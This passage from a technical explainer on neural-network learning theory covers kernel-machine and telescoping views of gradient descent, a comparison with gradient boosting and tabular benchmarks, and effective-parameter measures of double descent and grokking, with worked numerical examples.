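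A larger network for the two-dimensional version was almost perfect on familiar shapes but failed on a much more complex one. These results are evidence that the problem Domingos warned about often occurs. But the successful runs show that gradient descent can find a rule that works well outside the training examples, so the kernel form alone doesn't rule out extrapolation.

### Fixed coefficients for classifiers

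Bell and colleagues answered the objection about query-dependent coefficients for one important class of models. When the averaged gradient replaces the starting one, each training step adds an exact kernel machine whose coefficients are proportional to that step's loss gradients. A trained network is therefore a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. By their reduction theorem, the sum becomes a single kernel machine if the loss gradient on each training example stays constant throughout training.

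The loss gradient can stay constant even as errors shrink during training if we treat the log-softmax, the function that turns logits into log-probabilities, as the network's last layer. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so at every step its derivative is −1 with respect to that output and 0 with respect to all others. With more than two outputs, the kernel is a table with an entry for each pair of classes, and the fixed coefficients select the column for the correct class.

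The loss gradient depends on which operations we count as part of the network and which as part of the loss. For a two-class classifier with a sigmoid, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class.

| What we call the network's output | Loss gradient | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct class | $-(1-p)$ | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Probability | $-1/p$ | −2 | −1.01 |
| Log-probability | $-1$ | −1 | −1 |

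The kernel now includes the shrinking error that made the coefficients vary in Domingos's version. The weight gradient of $\ln p$ is $1-p$ times the weight gradient of the logit, so as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the training example's feature vector becomes 50 times shorter relative to the logit's gradient. The kernel therefore depends on how badly the network fitted the training example at each step, as well as on how similar the two inputs are for the network.

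The strict definition also requires a constant $b$, so Bell and colleagues started with the last layer's weights at zero. A network with ten classes then begins with a log-probability of about −2.3 for each class, whatever the input. With an ordinary random start, they can use the average initial output as the constant, but the result is approximate. Using the actual initial prediction makes $b$ depend on the query point again.

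Another drawback is that the feature map $\phi$ has to treat training examples and queries differently. A symmetric kernel must apply the same function $\phi$ to both of its inputs, but the exact formula averages the gradient along the step only for the query point. Bell and colleagues therefore attach a hidden label to every input, marking it as a training example or a query, and $\phi$ depends on that label.

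In the first step of the two-weight network, the kernel between the training input 1 and itself is 1.25 if both copies are treated as training inputs, and 1.325 if one is treated as the query. The prediction for a training example is exact only if we enter it as a query. The construction satisfies the definition of a kernel, but its value can jump when an identical query replaces a training input.

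The reduction does not extend to squared loss, whose gradient changes whenever the prediction does. Bell and colleagues left open which other losses allow it. A regression network is still an exact sum of kernel machines, but nobody has shown that it is in general a single kernel machine in the strict sense.

### An ordinary kernel machine as an approximation

A close approximation may be enough to explain predictions. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the finished network's tangent kernel, summed over its outputs and scaled so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. They trained a kernel machine with fixed coefficients on the same data as the network. Unlike Domingos, they did not derive the coefficients from the network's training history.

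Test inputs were ranked by the probability that the network and the kernel machine each gave to the correct class. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.7 in every experiment, including the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT on a test of grammatical judgement. The kernel machine's accuracy was also comparable to the network's. But a correlation of 0.7 still allows considerable disagreement about particular inputs. And because the kernel came from a trained network, the result doesn't mean that a kernel machine could have learned the task without one.

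### Gradient boosting as the same kind of sum

Friedman's gradient boosting usually starts from a constant prediction, such as the average label. In each round, it calculates the loss gradient on every training example and fits a small decision tree to the negatives of these gradients. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions about their features. Boosting adds the tree's output, multiplied by a step size $\gamma$, to the prediction.

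Suppose four houses of 50, 70, 120 and 150 square metres sold for 1, 2, 4 and 5 (in units of 100,000 euros). The initial prediction is the average, 3. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradients are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The best tree with a single question splits the houses between 70 and 120 square metres. Its leaves output the averages of the negative gradients, −1.5 for the small houses and +1.5 for the large ones. With $\gamma=0.1$, the new predictions are 2.85 for the small houses and 3.15 for the large ones.

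Each leaf's output is an average over the training examples in it, so we can write the tree's output as a weighted sum of loss gradients. Let $n_t(x)$ be the number of training examples in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$. Then

$$h_t(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}K^{\text{tree}}_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it},\qquad K^{\text{tree}}_t(x,x_i)=\begin{cases}1/n_t(x)&\text{if } x \text{ and } x_i \text{ share a leaf},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

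Adding up the rounds gives the boosted model, shown here above the telescoping model for plain SGD:

$$F_T(x)=h_0-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K^{\text{tree}}_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it},$$

$$\tilde f_{\theta_T}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}K_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it}.$$

Jeffares and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same structure and differ only in their kernels. Domingos had similarly described gradient descent in 2020 as a boosting algorithm in which each round adds a kernel machine that uses the current tangent kernel.

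The two sums have the same form, but the boosting sum is exact for trees that output leaf averages, while the telescoping model is an approximation. Boosting also leaves finished trees unchanged, so deleting the fifth tree from a trained model subtracts exactly that tree's term from every prediction. Retraining without the fifth round instead would give a different result. A network doesn't store its steps separately, because each step changes weights that all the others use.

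The kernel depends on the labels in both boosted trees and networks. Boosting chooses each tree's splits to fit the current loss gradients, and a network's earlier updates determine its later tangent kernels. Because the kernels and loss gradients change from round to round, a boosted model is generally not a single kernel machine with the tree kernel and fixed coefficients either. The resemblance gives no reason to expect the two methods to perform equally well, but it allows them to be compared through their kernels.

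### Bounded and unbounded weights

For any input, the tree kernel's values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In the example, the values for a house of 100 square metres are ½ for each of the two large houses and 0 for the small ones. A warehouse of 10,000 square metres falls in the same leaf, so it has the same values. One round of boosting can therefore change a prediction by at most $\gamma$ times the largest loss gradient, which in this example is 0.2, whatever the input.

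Tangent kernels have no such limit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, whatever the weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights also grows tenfold, and so does the kernel between that input and every training example. If a training step changes the prediction at a typical input by 0.2, it changes the prediction at 10 times that input by about 2. Small errors in what the network has learned can therefore become large errors at inputs far outside the usual range.

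The unlimited response can also help. If prices keep rising with floor area, a network can continue the trend beyond the largest house in the training data, while a boosted model predicts the same price for every house larger than its last dividing line. Which kernel works better on unusual inputs depends on how the true outcome behaves there.

### The test on four tabular datasets

In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues reported that boosted trees outperform neural networks especially on datasets with irregular features, such as those with a few extreme values. Jeffares and colleagues proposed that the difference between the networks' and trees' kernels could explain this. If the tangent kernel's values for an unusual test input are unlike those seen in training, the network's predictions should worsen more than the trees'.

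They tested this on four regression datasets with more than 20,000 examples each: houses, superconduct, california and house_sales. They measured an example's irregularity by its distance from the median along the direction in which the inputs vary most (the first principal component). They set aside the most distant 10 per cent as irregular and trained both models only on the rest. They then tested the models on sets of 4,000 examples, increasing the share $p$ of irregular examples from one set to the next.

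The network had three layers of width 64 with ReLU activations. Both models got a search over 25 random hyperparameter settings, and the experiment used four random seeds. The researchers tracked the difference in mean squared error (MSE) between network and trees, relative to the difference without irregular examples:

$$\frac{\text{MSE}^{\,p}_{\text{network}}-\text{MSE}^{\,p}_{\text{trees}}}{\text{MSE}^{\,0}_{\text{network}}-\text{MSE}^{\,0}_{\text{trees}}}.$$

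The kernel-norm ratio compares the size of the kernel values for test inputs with their size for training inputs. Each input's kernel values with all training examples form a vector. The numerator is the length of the longest such vector among the test inputs at each step, averaged over the steps, and the denominator is the same quantity for the training inputs. A ratio above 1 means that, on average over the run, some test inputs receive more extreme weights than any training input.

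The trees did better than the network on all four datasets even without irregular examples. As the share of irregular examples grew, both the gap and the network's kernel-norm ratio increased on all four. On california, the ratio stayed well below 1, so the gap can widen without kernel values that are extreme relative to training. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that the california training set may have contained inputs that were unusual in ways their measure missed.

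In the kernel comparison, the trees' ratio can never rise above 1, so the network's ratio is the informative one. Every test input lands in a leaf that contains training examples and gets the same weights as they do, so the largest length among test inputs can't exceed the largest among training inputs.

Even so, the experiment shows only that two quantities rose together as the researchers added irregular examples. Any property that becomes more extreme at unusual inputs, such as input size, would also have correlated with the gap. The ratio depends on the single most extreme test input at each step, while the error is averaged over 4,000 test inputs. A stronger test would check whether the inputs with the largest kernel values also have the largest errors. Better still, one could limit the kernel values, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the gap narrows.

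The setup also differs from the observation it was meant to explain. McElfresh and colleagues compared whole datasets, in which irregular examples can occur in both the training and test data. Jeffares and colleagues removed irregular examples from the training data, so they measured how well the models perform on inputs unlike those they were trained on. They also took logarithms of skewed features, which pulls in extreme values and probably made the problem milder than in raw data.

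### Networks and trees on tables since 2025

That experiment's premise that boosted trees generally beat networks on tabular data has become less true since 2024. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets in about 25 million runs. Recent networks such as TabM and RealMLP performed about as well as boosted trees or better when they were given more time and *TabArena* combined the predictions of several versions of each model. Boosted trees remained strong competitors.

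Larger gains have come from tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabICLv2*, which present competing models of this kind, both report that such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium size. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newer foundation models won about 83 per cent of comparisons on 189 classification tasks in the benchmark TabBench V2.

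Boosted trees still score higher on some data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.819 on the medical dataset MIMIC, compared with 0.792 for TabPFN-3, and 0.792 on eICU, another medical dataset, compared with 0.759. On smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease, TabPFN-3 scored higher, but by less than the variation between runs.

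For a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a telescoping sum over training steps would contain no terms for the user's examples. TabPFN learns from synthetic tables, and its weights do not change when someone uses it on a new table, as *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains. The user's examples are part of the input, so the sum would run only over the synthetic tables. The comparison between tangent kernels and tree kernels therefore still applies to networks trained on the user's table, such as TabM, but doesn't explain why TabPFN does better or worse than boosted trees.

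The main rankings also don't test irregular inputs. All 51 TabArena tasks draw their training and test data from the same distribution, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used three datasets, on credit, voting and lead exposure in children, where the test data came from different groups or places than the training data. Every foundation model did worse on the shifted data, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift.

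## Measuring learned complexity in double descent and grokking

Statistics textbooks say that test error follows a U shape as models become more complex, because models that are too simple miss patterns in the data and models that are too complex also fit its random errors. Two observations about neural networks seem to contradict this. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger. In grokking, test performance improves long after the network has fitted its training data. Both are puzzling if complexity means the number of weights, which only limits what a network could learn. Two training runs of the same network can learn very different things, so Jeffares and colleagues used the telescoping model to measure the complexity of what a run learned, based on how strongly each prediction depends on each training label.

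### From errors to label weights

A smoother is a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The simplest smoothers average the labels of similar training inputs. With squared loss and a single output, the telescoping model almost has this form, because each step changes the prediction in proportion to the differences between the labels and earlier predictions, which are themselves built partly from the labels.

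Let $\mathbf y$ be the list of all $n$ training labels. Suppose that before step $t$ the model's prediction at every input $x$ is $s_{t-1}(x)\cdot\mathbf y+c_{t-1}(x)$. The list $s_{t-1}(x)$ holds one label weight for each training example, and the remainder $c_{t-1}(x)$ multiplies no label. The gap between label and prediction on example $i$ is then

$$y_i-s_{t-1}(x_i)\cdot\mathbf y-c_{t-1}(x_i)=\big(e_i-s_{t-1}(x_i)\big)\cdot\mathbf y-c_{t-1}(x_i),$$

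where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Putting this gap into the linearised contribution of a plain SGD step and collecting the terms that multiply labels gives a recursion:

$$s_t(x)=s_{t-1}(x)+\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}K_t(x,x_i)\big(e_i-s_{t-1}(x_i)\big),$$

$$c_t(x)=c_{t-1}(x)-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}K_t(x,x_i)\,c_{t-1}(x_i).$$

Before training, all label weights are zero and the remainder is the initial prediction, $f_{\theta_0}(x)$. The prediction therefore starts in the required form, and the recursion preserves that form at every step. Jeffares and colleagues also derive longer versions of the recursion for momentum, weight decay and AdamW.

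The two-weight network has only one training example, so each list of label weights is a single number. With the same step size of 0.1 and label of 2 as before, the kernel is 1.25 in the first step. The label weight rises from 0 to $0.1\times1.25=0.125$, and the remainder falls from 0.5 to $0.5\times(1-0.125)=0.4375$. In the second step the kernel is 1.5781. The label weight rises to $0.125+0.15781\times(1-0.125)\approx0.2631$, and the remainder falls to $0.4375\times(1-0.15781)\approx0.3685$.

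| | Before training | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label weight | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2631 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.3685 |
| Prediction (2 × label weight + remainder) | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.8946 |

The telescoping model gave 0.8929 after two steps, slightly less than the recursion's 0.8946, because it uses the actual weight updates, which depend on the real network's error. The recursion replaces the real prediction after step 1, 0.69875, with its own estimate of 0.6875, so it overestimates the remaining error. In the recursion, an inaccuracy at one step can therefore affect later ones, so small steps matter even more than in the telescoping model, where this does not happen.

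### Effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, adapted a classical measure of a smoother's complexity so that it works for any set of inputs. For $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the number of effective parameters is $n$ times the average squared length of the label weights:

$$p=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|s(x_j)\|^2.$$

If a model always predicts the average of all $n$ labels, each label weight is $1/n$. The squared length is $n\times1/n^2=1/n$, and the model has one effective parameter. If it averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples, the squared length is $1/k$, and it has $n/k$ effective parameters. When $k=1$, each prediction copies a single label, and the model has $n$ effective parameters. Ordinary linear regression with fewer coefficients than examples has as many effective parameters on its training inputs as it has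 coefficients, which is where the name comes from.

The squared length also measures how strongly random errors in the labels affect the prediction. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and the label weights are fixed, they give the prediction a variance of $\|s(x)\|^2\sigma^2$. Averaged over the inputs, this variance is $p\,\sigma^2/n$. It is smaller when the weight is spread over many labels, because their errors partly cancel.

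Label weights that are never negative and add up to 1 give between 1 and $n$ effective parameters. A network's label weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. The earlier example had two similar training inputs, A and B, each with a kernel value of 1.1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. After one step of size 0.5, the label weights at A are 0.275 for A's own label and 0.225 for B's. After two steps they are 0.424 and 0.326. We now add two query points, C and D. C has a kernel value of 1 with both training inputs, while D has 1.2 with A and 0.8 with B.

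| Effective parameters after | 1 step | 14 steps | 50 steps | Full convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs A and B | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Query point C | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Query point D | 0.26 | 2.05 | 4.41 | 5 |

At the end of training, the model predicts the labels of A and B exactly. At C it predicts the average of the two labels, which is the simplest possible prediction when the label weights add up to 1. At D the weights are 1.5 on A's label and −0.5 on B's, so an error of 0.1 in A's label shifts the prediction by 0.15. The same trained model is therefore simple at one new input, C, and complex at another, D.

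### Separate counts for training and test inputs

Once a smoother with no remainder fits any set of labels perfectly, its prediction at each training input is that input's own label, and the count on the training inputs is $n$. This count does not measure how the model behaves on other inputs. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) illustrates this with three kernel regressions fitted to the same ten points from a noisy sine wave. All three curves pass through every point and have the same complexity on the training inputs. Between the points, one gives reasonable predictions and the other two are far off.

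Curth and her co-authors point out that older statistical work mostly studied error at the training inputs, with freshly drawn labels. All models that fit the training data perfectly make identical predictions at those inputs, so a second descent is impossible there. This may be one reason statisticians did not report double descent earlier.

The recursion contains only training labels, so one can measure complexity on test inputs and compare the two counts without knowing the test labels.

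### Double descent in trees and linear regression

Belkin and colleagues, who popularised the term double descent in 2019, found the pattern in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Curth and colleagues repeated the non-neural experiments and found that each one had switched between two ways of adding parameters. Their main experiments used 10,000 MNIST images.

In the tree experiment, a single tree first grows leaves until it can't grow any further. After that, the only way to add parameters is to average the predictions of several full-grown trees, and test error then starts to fall again. Averaging lowers the number of effective parameters. If two trees each copy a different training label at some query point, their average gives each label a weight of ½, which lowers the count from $n$ to $n/2$. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in test error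 by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression. With more features than the $n$ training examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Curth and colleagues show that this is equivalent to condensing the features into $n$ combinations and fitting those, so extra features improve the combinations without increasing the number of fitted coefficients. As features are added, the effective parameters on training inputs stay at $n$, while those on test inputs fall. When they plotted test error against the effective parameters on test inputs instead of the raw number of parameters, the double descent curve became U-shaped in all three experiments.

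### The replication with neural networks

That study left out neural networks because it had no way to write their predictions in terms of labels. The label-weight recursion made this possible. Jeffares and colleagues repeated the only neural-network experiment by Belkin and colleagues that had two classes, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to 8 by 8 pixels, then used 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The networks had one hidden layer of between 1 and 5,000 ReLU neurons, with about 66 weights per neuron. Training used squared loss and SGD with momentum. It ran for up to 30,000 epochs but stopped earlier if the network classified every training image correctly or the loss stopped improving.

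Test error, averaged over four random seeds, showed the double descent shape. The number of effective parameters on the training images rose steadily with width. On the test images, it fell once the network was wide enough to fit the training data perfectly. The largest networks, with about 330,000 weights, had therefore learned a simpler function for new images than some much smaller networks had.

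These networks differed in width, but the stopping rule also let them train for different numbers of steps. In the example with A and B, training for fewer steps would lower both counts of effective parameters. Here one count rose and the other fell, so shorter training alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The same researchers also trained networks to tell 3s from 5s in MNIST. On this easy task, neither training nor test error got worse at any width. The double descent shape appeared after they added 20 per cent label noise to the training data. As test error fell past the point of perfect fit, the gap between the two counts again widened. A third dataset, the artificial MNIST-1D with 15 per cent label noise, gave the same result for the test count.

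The variance formula gives a reason why label noise matters. If each label of 0 or 1 has a 20 per cent chance of being flipped, the variance of the label errors is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 effective parameters on the test inputs, all of that variance passes into the test predictions. With 100 effective parameters, the variance passed on is only 0.016. Having more effective parameters on the test inputs therefore increases the test error caused by label noise, at least as long as the label weights can be treated as fixed.

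The evidence for a U-shape is weaker for networks than for trees and linear regression. Jeffares and colleagues plotted error and effective parameters against width. Their plots show that the two change together, but not whether test error is a U-shaped function of the test count.

### Grokking in two kinds of network

Two earlier explanations of grokking seemed to conflict. In 2022 Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attributed it to weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights that started out too large, and demonstrated this on MNIST. Kumar and colleagues then constructed a regression task in which grokking occurs while the weights grow, and attributed it to a change from nearly constant gradients to gradients that adapt to the task. Jeffares and colleagues replicated both experiments, running each for 100,000 steps, to see whether the two cases had something in common.

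In the regression task, each input has 100 coordinates and the target is half the square of a weighted sum of them. The network trains on 550 examples and averages the outputs of 500 hidden neurons, each of which computes $h+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}h^2$ from its own weighted sum $h$. The constant $\varepsilon$ controls how well the network suits the task. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the neurons are almost linear and have to change a lot before they can represent a square.

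The MNIST run used the reduced step size described earlier, 1,000 images, and a three-layer network with initial weights six times their usual size.

In both experiments, the number of effective parameters on test inputs fell below the number on training inputs as test error improved late in training. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ instead of 0.2, the regression network generalised sooner and the gap between the two counts opened sooner. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, test error got worse before it improved, and the test count rose above the training count before falling below it. On MNIST, larger initial weights delayed both generalisation and the gap.

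When the MNIST network started from weights of ordinary size, it found a good solution in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters. Passing the output through a sigmoid reduced the number of effective parameters further. Enlarged weights produce initial predictions far outside the labels' range of 0 to 1, and the network must first learn to bring them down.

Jeffares and colleagues suggest that grokking may be a transition to benign overfitting, where a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. Agreement across several settings is better evidence than a single matching curve. But the two counts describe the whole network, so they don't locate the change in particular layers, which Eichin and colleagues' scores did for a transformer.

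### Label weights that depend on the labels

In nearest-neighbour averaging, the label weights depend only on the inputs. Statisticians call such a model a linear smoother, and the variance formula applies to it directly. A network's label weights also depend on the labels, which shape its tangent kernel during training. Jeffares and colleagues acknowledge this and call the network an adaptive smoother, like a decision tree whose splits depend on the labels.

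This weakens the interpretation of the squared length. In the two-weight network, the label weight after two steps is 0.263, which suggests that raising the label by 0.01 would raise the prediction by 0.00263. Retraining with the higher label raises the prediction by 0.00325. About half of the difference comes from the label's effect on the kernel and the rest from linearisation error. A network can therefore be more sensitive to label errors than its effective parameters indicate.

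Allerbo and Schön tested how much the dependence on labels matters for performance. They trained networks on random numbers in place of the true labels, recorded the label weights, and then multiplied these weights by the true labels. They used the label weights at artificial inputs to decide when to stop training, aiming for predictions that vary about as much as the labels do. They also extended the recursion to cross-entropy by adding to the kernel a factor that depends on the current predictions. Each network had one hidden layer of 200 neurons and was trained on 500 examples. The table gives the median result over ten random samples of the data, measured as accuracy for the two image datasets and as the share of variance explained for the others.

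| Dataset | Network trained on true labels | Label weights built without them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Steel production | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Computer run time | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Superconductors | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Power consumption | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The networks lost little or no performance, except on MNIST. Training on zeros instead of random numbers gave almost identical results. Random forests fell from 0.83 to 0.29 on MNIST, because useful splits in a tree depend on the labels. The comparison slightly favours the label-free networks, because a fifth of the standard networks' data was held out to decide when to stop training.

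Treating the label weights as fixed may therefore be a reasonable approximation for small networks on small datasets. It is least safe for the regression version of grokking, where, according to Kumar and colleagues, the network succeeds because its gradients adapt to the task. Label weights built from random labels would miss that adaptation.

### Grokking when there is nothing to learn

Effective parameters also leave out the remainder, the part of the prediction that comes from the network's initial output. Allerbo and Schön include it in their theorem, where the prediction equals the initial output plus the label weights multiplied by the differences between the labels and the initial training predictions, with an error at most proportional to the step size. The initial output disappears from the formula only if it is zero everywhere.

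Omitting the remainder can hide grokking entirely. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in linear regression with fixed features, gradient descent and weight decay. In its simplest case, every label is zero, so the label weights multiply only zeros and the entire prediction is remainder.

An extreme example with two features shows the mechanism. The model has two weights, both starting at 1. The training input has features $(1,0)$, the test input has features $(0,1)$, and the correct output is 0 for both. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay strength of 0.001, each step multiplies the two weights by

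$$1-0.1\times(1+0.001)=0.8999\qquad\text{and}\qquad1-0.1\times0.001=0.9999.$$

The training prediction drops below 0.01 after 44 steps. The test prediction takes about 46,000 steps, because only weight decay acts on the second weight.

The two inputs share no features, so the label weight and the number of effective parameters at the test input are always zero. At the training input, the count rises close to 1 within the first few dozen steps. The gap between the two counts has almost reached its full size by step 44, and neither count changes noticeably when the model generalises, after about a thousand times as many steps.

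The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to any target that a linear model on the given features can represent. With enough examples and features, a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. In their experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, the delay depended on the training settings in a similar way.

In the MNIST replication the counts did move with test error, so the label weights must have changed there too. But those networks also started with very large predictions and used weight decay, so a shrinking remainder could account for part of the improvement. Tracking the average size of the remainder alongside the two counts would help separate the two effects.

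### A count of prime numbers

A quantity can also follow test error closely without explaining it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd theory in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They rounded the weights of networks from published examples of double descent and grokking and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance in both cases without using test labels, but that is not a good reason to train networks to have more or fewer prime weights.

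The effective parameters have the same two properties, so neither property is enough to establish an explanation. The effective parameters are also linked to label noise through the variance formula. This link supports the double descent results on noisy labels. It gives less support to the grokking results, because neither replication added label noise and the regression targets are an exact function of the inputs.

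No experiment has changed a network's label weights while holding everything else fixed, so the direction of cause and effect is unknown. A measure can also be useful by predicting something new. Curth and colleagues used the test count to choose among boosted models that all had zero training error, and it helped identify ones that did well on new data. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't involve neural networks.

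Jeffares and van der Schaar also question how much either phenomenon matters in practice. Double descent usually disappears with suitable regularisation or early stopping, and studies of how language models improve with size have generally not found it. Grokking mostly occurs on small artificial datasets or with greatly enlarged initial weights. They argue that researchers should use these phenomena to test broad theories of learning rather than explain each one separately, and mention effective parameters as a tool that came out of this research.

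### Other accounts of grokking

Later work suggests that grokking has more than one cause. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found delayed generalization in a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent, without weight decay or unusual initial weights. Its loss is $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the margin, which is positive when the classification is correct and grows in size with distance from the decision boundary.

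Late in training, almost all of the gradient in this model comes from the support vectors, the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If one class has more of them, they pull the model's constant term away from its best value, which shifts the boundary and makes test predictions worse. The constant term eventually settles, while the other weights keep growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Its relative effect therefore fades slowly, taking from step 100 to step 10,000 to halve. Vedantam and colleagues also saw the predicted behaviour of the constant term in a deep network on MNIST.

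This mechanism doesn't require the gradients of the output to change, and in a linear model they are constant. It therefore conflicts with any claim that grokking always requires a network to develop new features, as does Xu and colleagues' theorem. Neither result rules out feature changes as the cause of grokking in Kumar and colleagues' task or in modular addition. Vedantam and colleagues use a loss other than squared error, so the recursion in this section would need to be modified to give effective parameters for their model.

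Measured complexity also depends on when in training it is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) examined effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a network's internal representations use. On modular addition, the networks that grokked fastest had an effective rank of about 50 when they began to generalise and about 7 after 200,000 steps. The slowest went from about 10 to about 4. Measuring at the transition would have overstated the complexity of the final solution several times over and made networks that ended up similar look very different. Effective rank differs from effective parameters, which Jeffares and colleagues tracked through the whole run. Still, the gap between their two counts when the network begins to generalise may differ considerably from the gap once it is fully trained.

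## What happens when gradients stop changing, and why trained weights can be averaged

The telescoping model needs a new gradient at every step because a network's gradients change during training. If they stop changing, it becomes much simpler. Suppose that after step $t^*$ the weight gradient at the query point keeps the same value for the rest of the run. Every later contribution then multiplies this one gradient by a weight update, and the contributions collapse into a single term:

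$$f_{\theta_T}(x)=f_{\theta_{t^*}}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t^*}}(x)\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_{t^*}).$$

This is the single linearisation, started at step $t^*$ instead of at the beginning of training, and in this case it has no error. Researchers call this case the constant-gradient regime, or lazy training.

When gradients stop changing, the order of a fixed set of updates also stops affecting their contributions. In the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$, where gradients do change, suppose $u$ starts at 1 and $v$ at 0.5. One update raises $u$ by 0.1 and another raises $v$ by 0.2. At $x=1$, the update to $u$ contributes 0.05 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes second. With a constant gradient, it would contribute 0.05 either way. Training on the same batches in a different order would still change the updates themselves, because each one depends on the errors that remain at that point.

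### Why very wide networks come close

The tangent kernel stays constant in Jacot and colleagues' infinite-width limit because many weights contribute to each change in the output, so each needs to move only slightly. Plenk and colleagues bound the output's second derivatives within a fixed distance of the initial weights. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for layers of width $n$, so making the layers four times as wide roughly halves the amount by which the gradient can change. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel also stays stable in sufficiently wide transformers that start from pretrained weights.

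Such theorems give little guidance on how wide a particular network has to be. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, trained networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer on simulated data. The networks' prediction errors were about three times as large as those of the kernel machines they should have matched. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the network's error by 7 per cent but hardly changed that of most of the kernel machines. However, the researchers generated the data from one of the kernels, which favoured the kernel machines, and they did not track the networks' own kernels. Unfinished training could therefore explain part of the gap.

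### How gradients change in real networks

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet-20 over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR images. They measured changes in the pattern of kernel values, ignoring overall size. The kernel changed quickly for two or three epochs and then more slowly, at a steady speed that never fell to zero, even when the step size stayed constant.

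To test how much these changes affect performance, they trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then froze its gradients and continued with the linearised model. Freezing after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error from freezing at the start. To match ordinary training, they had to wait until epoch 30 to 90 (15 to 45 per cent of the run). In the first few epochs, ordinary training kept its advantage over the frozen version even with very small steps, so large steps can't be the only reason for that advantage.

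Later measurements also showed fast change at first, but they differ on what follows. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), a vision transformer's kernel hardly changed after the first 50 to 200 of 800 epochs. That measurement used only ten training points, so the kernel may have kept changing at other inputs. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that during training at the edge of stability, the kernel kept shifting towards patterns that match the training targets, and did so fastest while the largest curvature of the loss was falling.

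Gradients can change quickly during fine-tuning, even though the weights start close to a good solution. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on one task. As it trained, they repeatedly calculated how its outputs would respond, to first order, to a fixed weight change taken from another task. The response had turned by 45 degrees after a median of 16 steps. The turning levelled off by step 50, when the weights had covered only about a fifth of their final distance. The size of the response hardly changed, so tracking size alone would have wrongly suggested that the network was in the constant-gradient regime.

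Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights can make fine-tuning closer to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) tests this on RoBERTa, a language model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows how far the fine-tuned model's outputs were from those of a separately trained linearised model.

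| Penalty strength | Grammar task: distance | Accuracy | Sentiment task: distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
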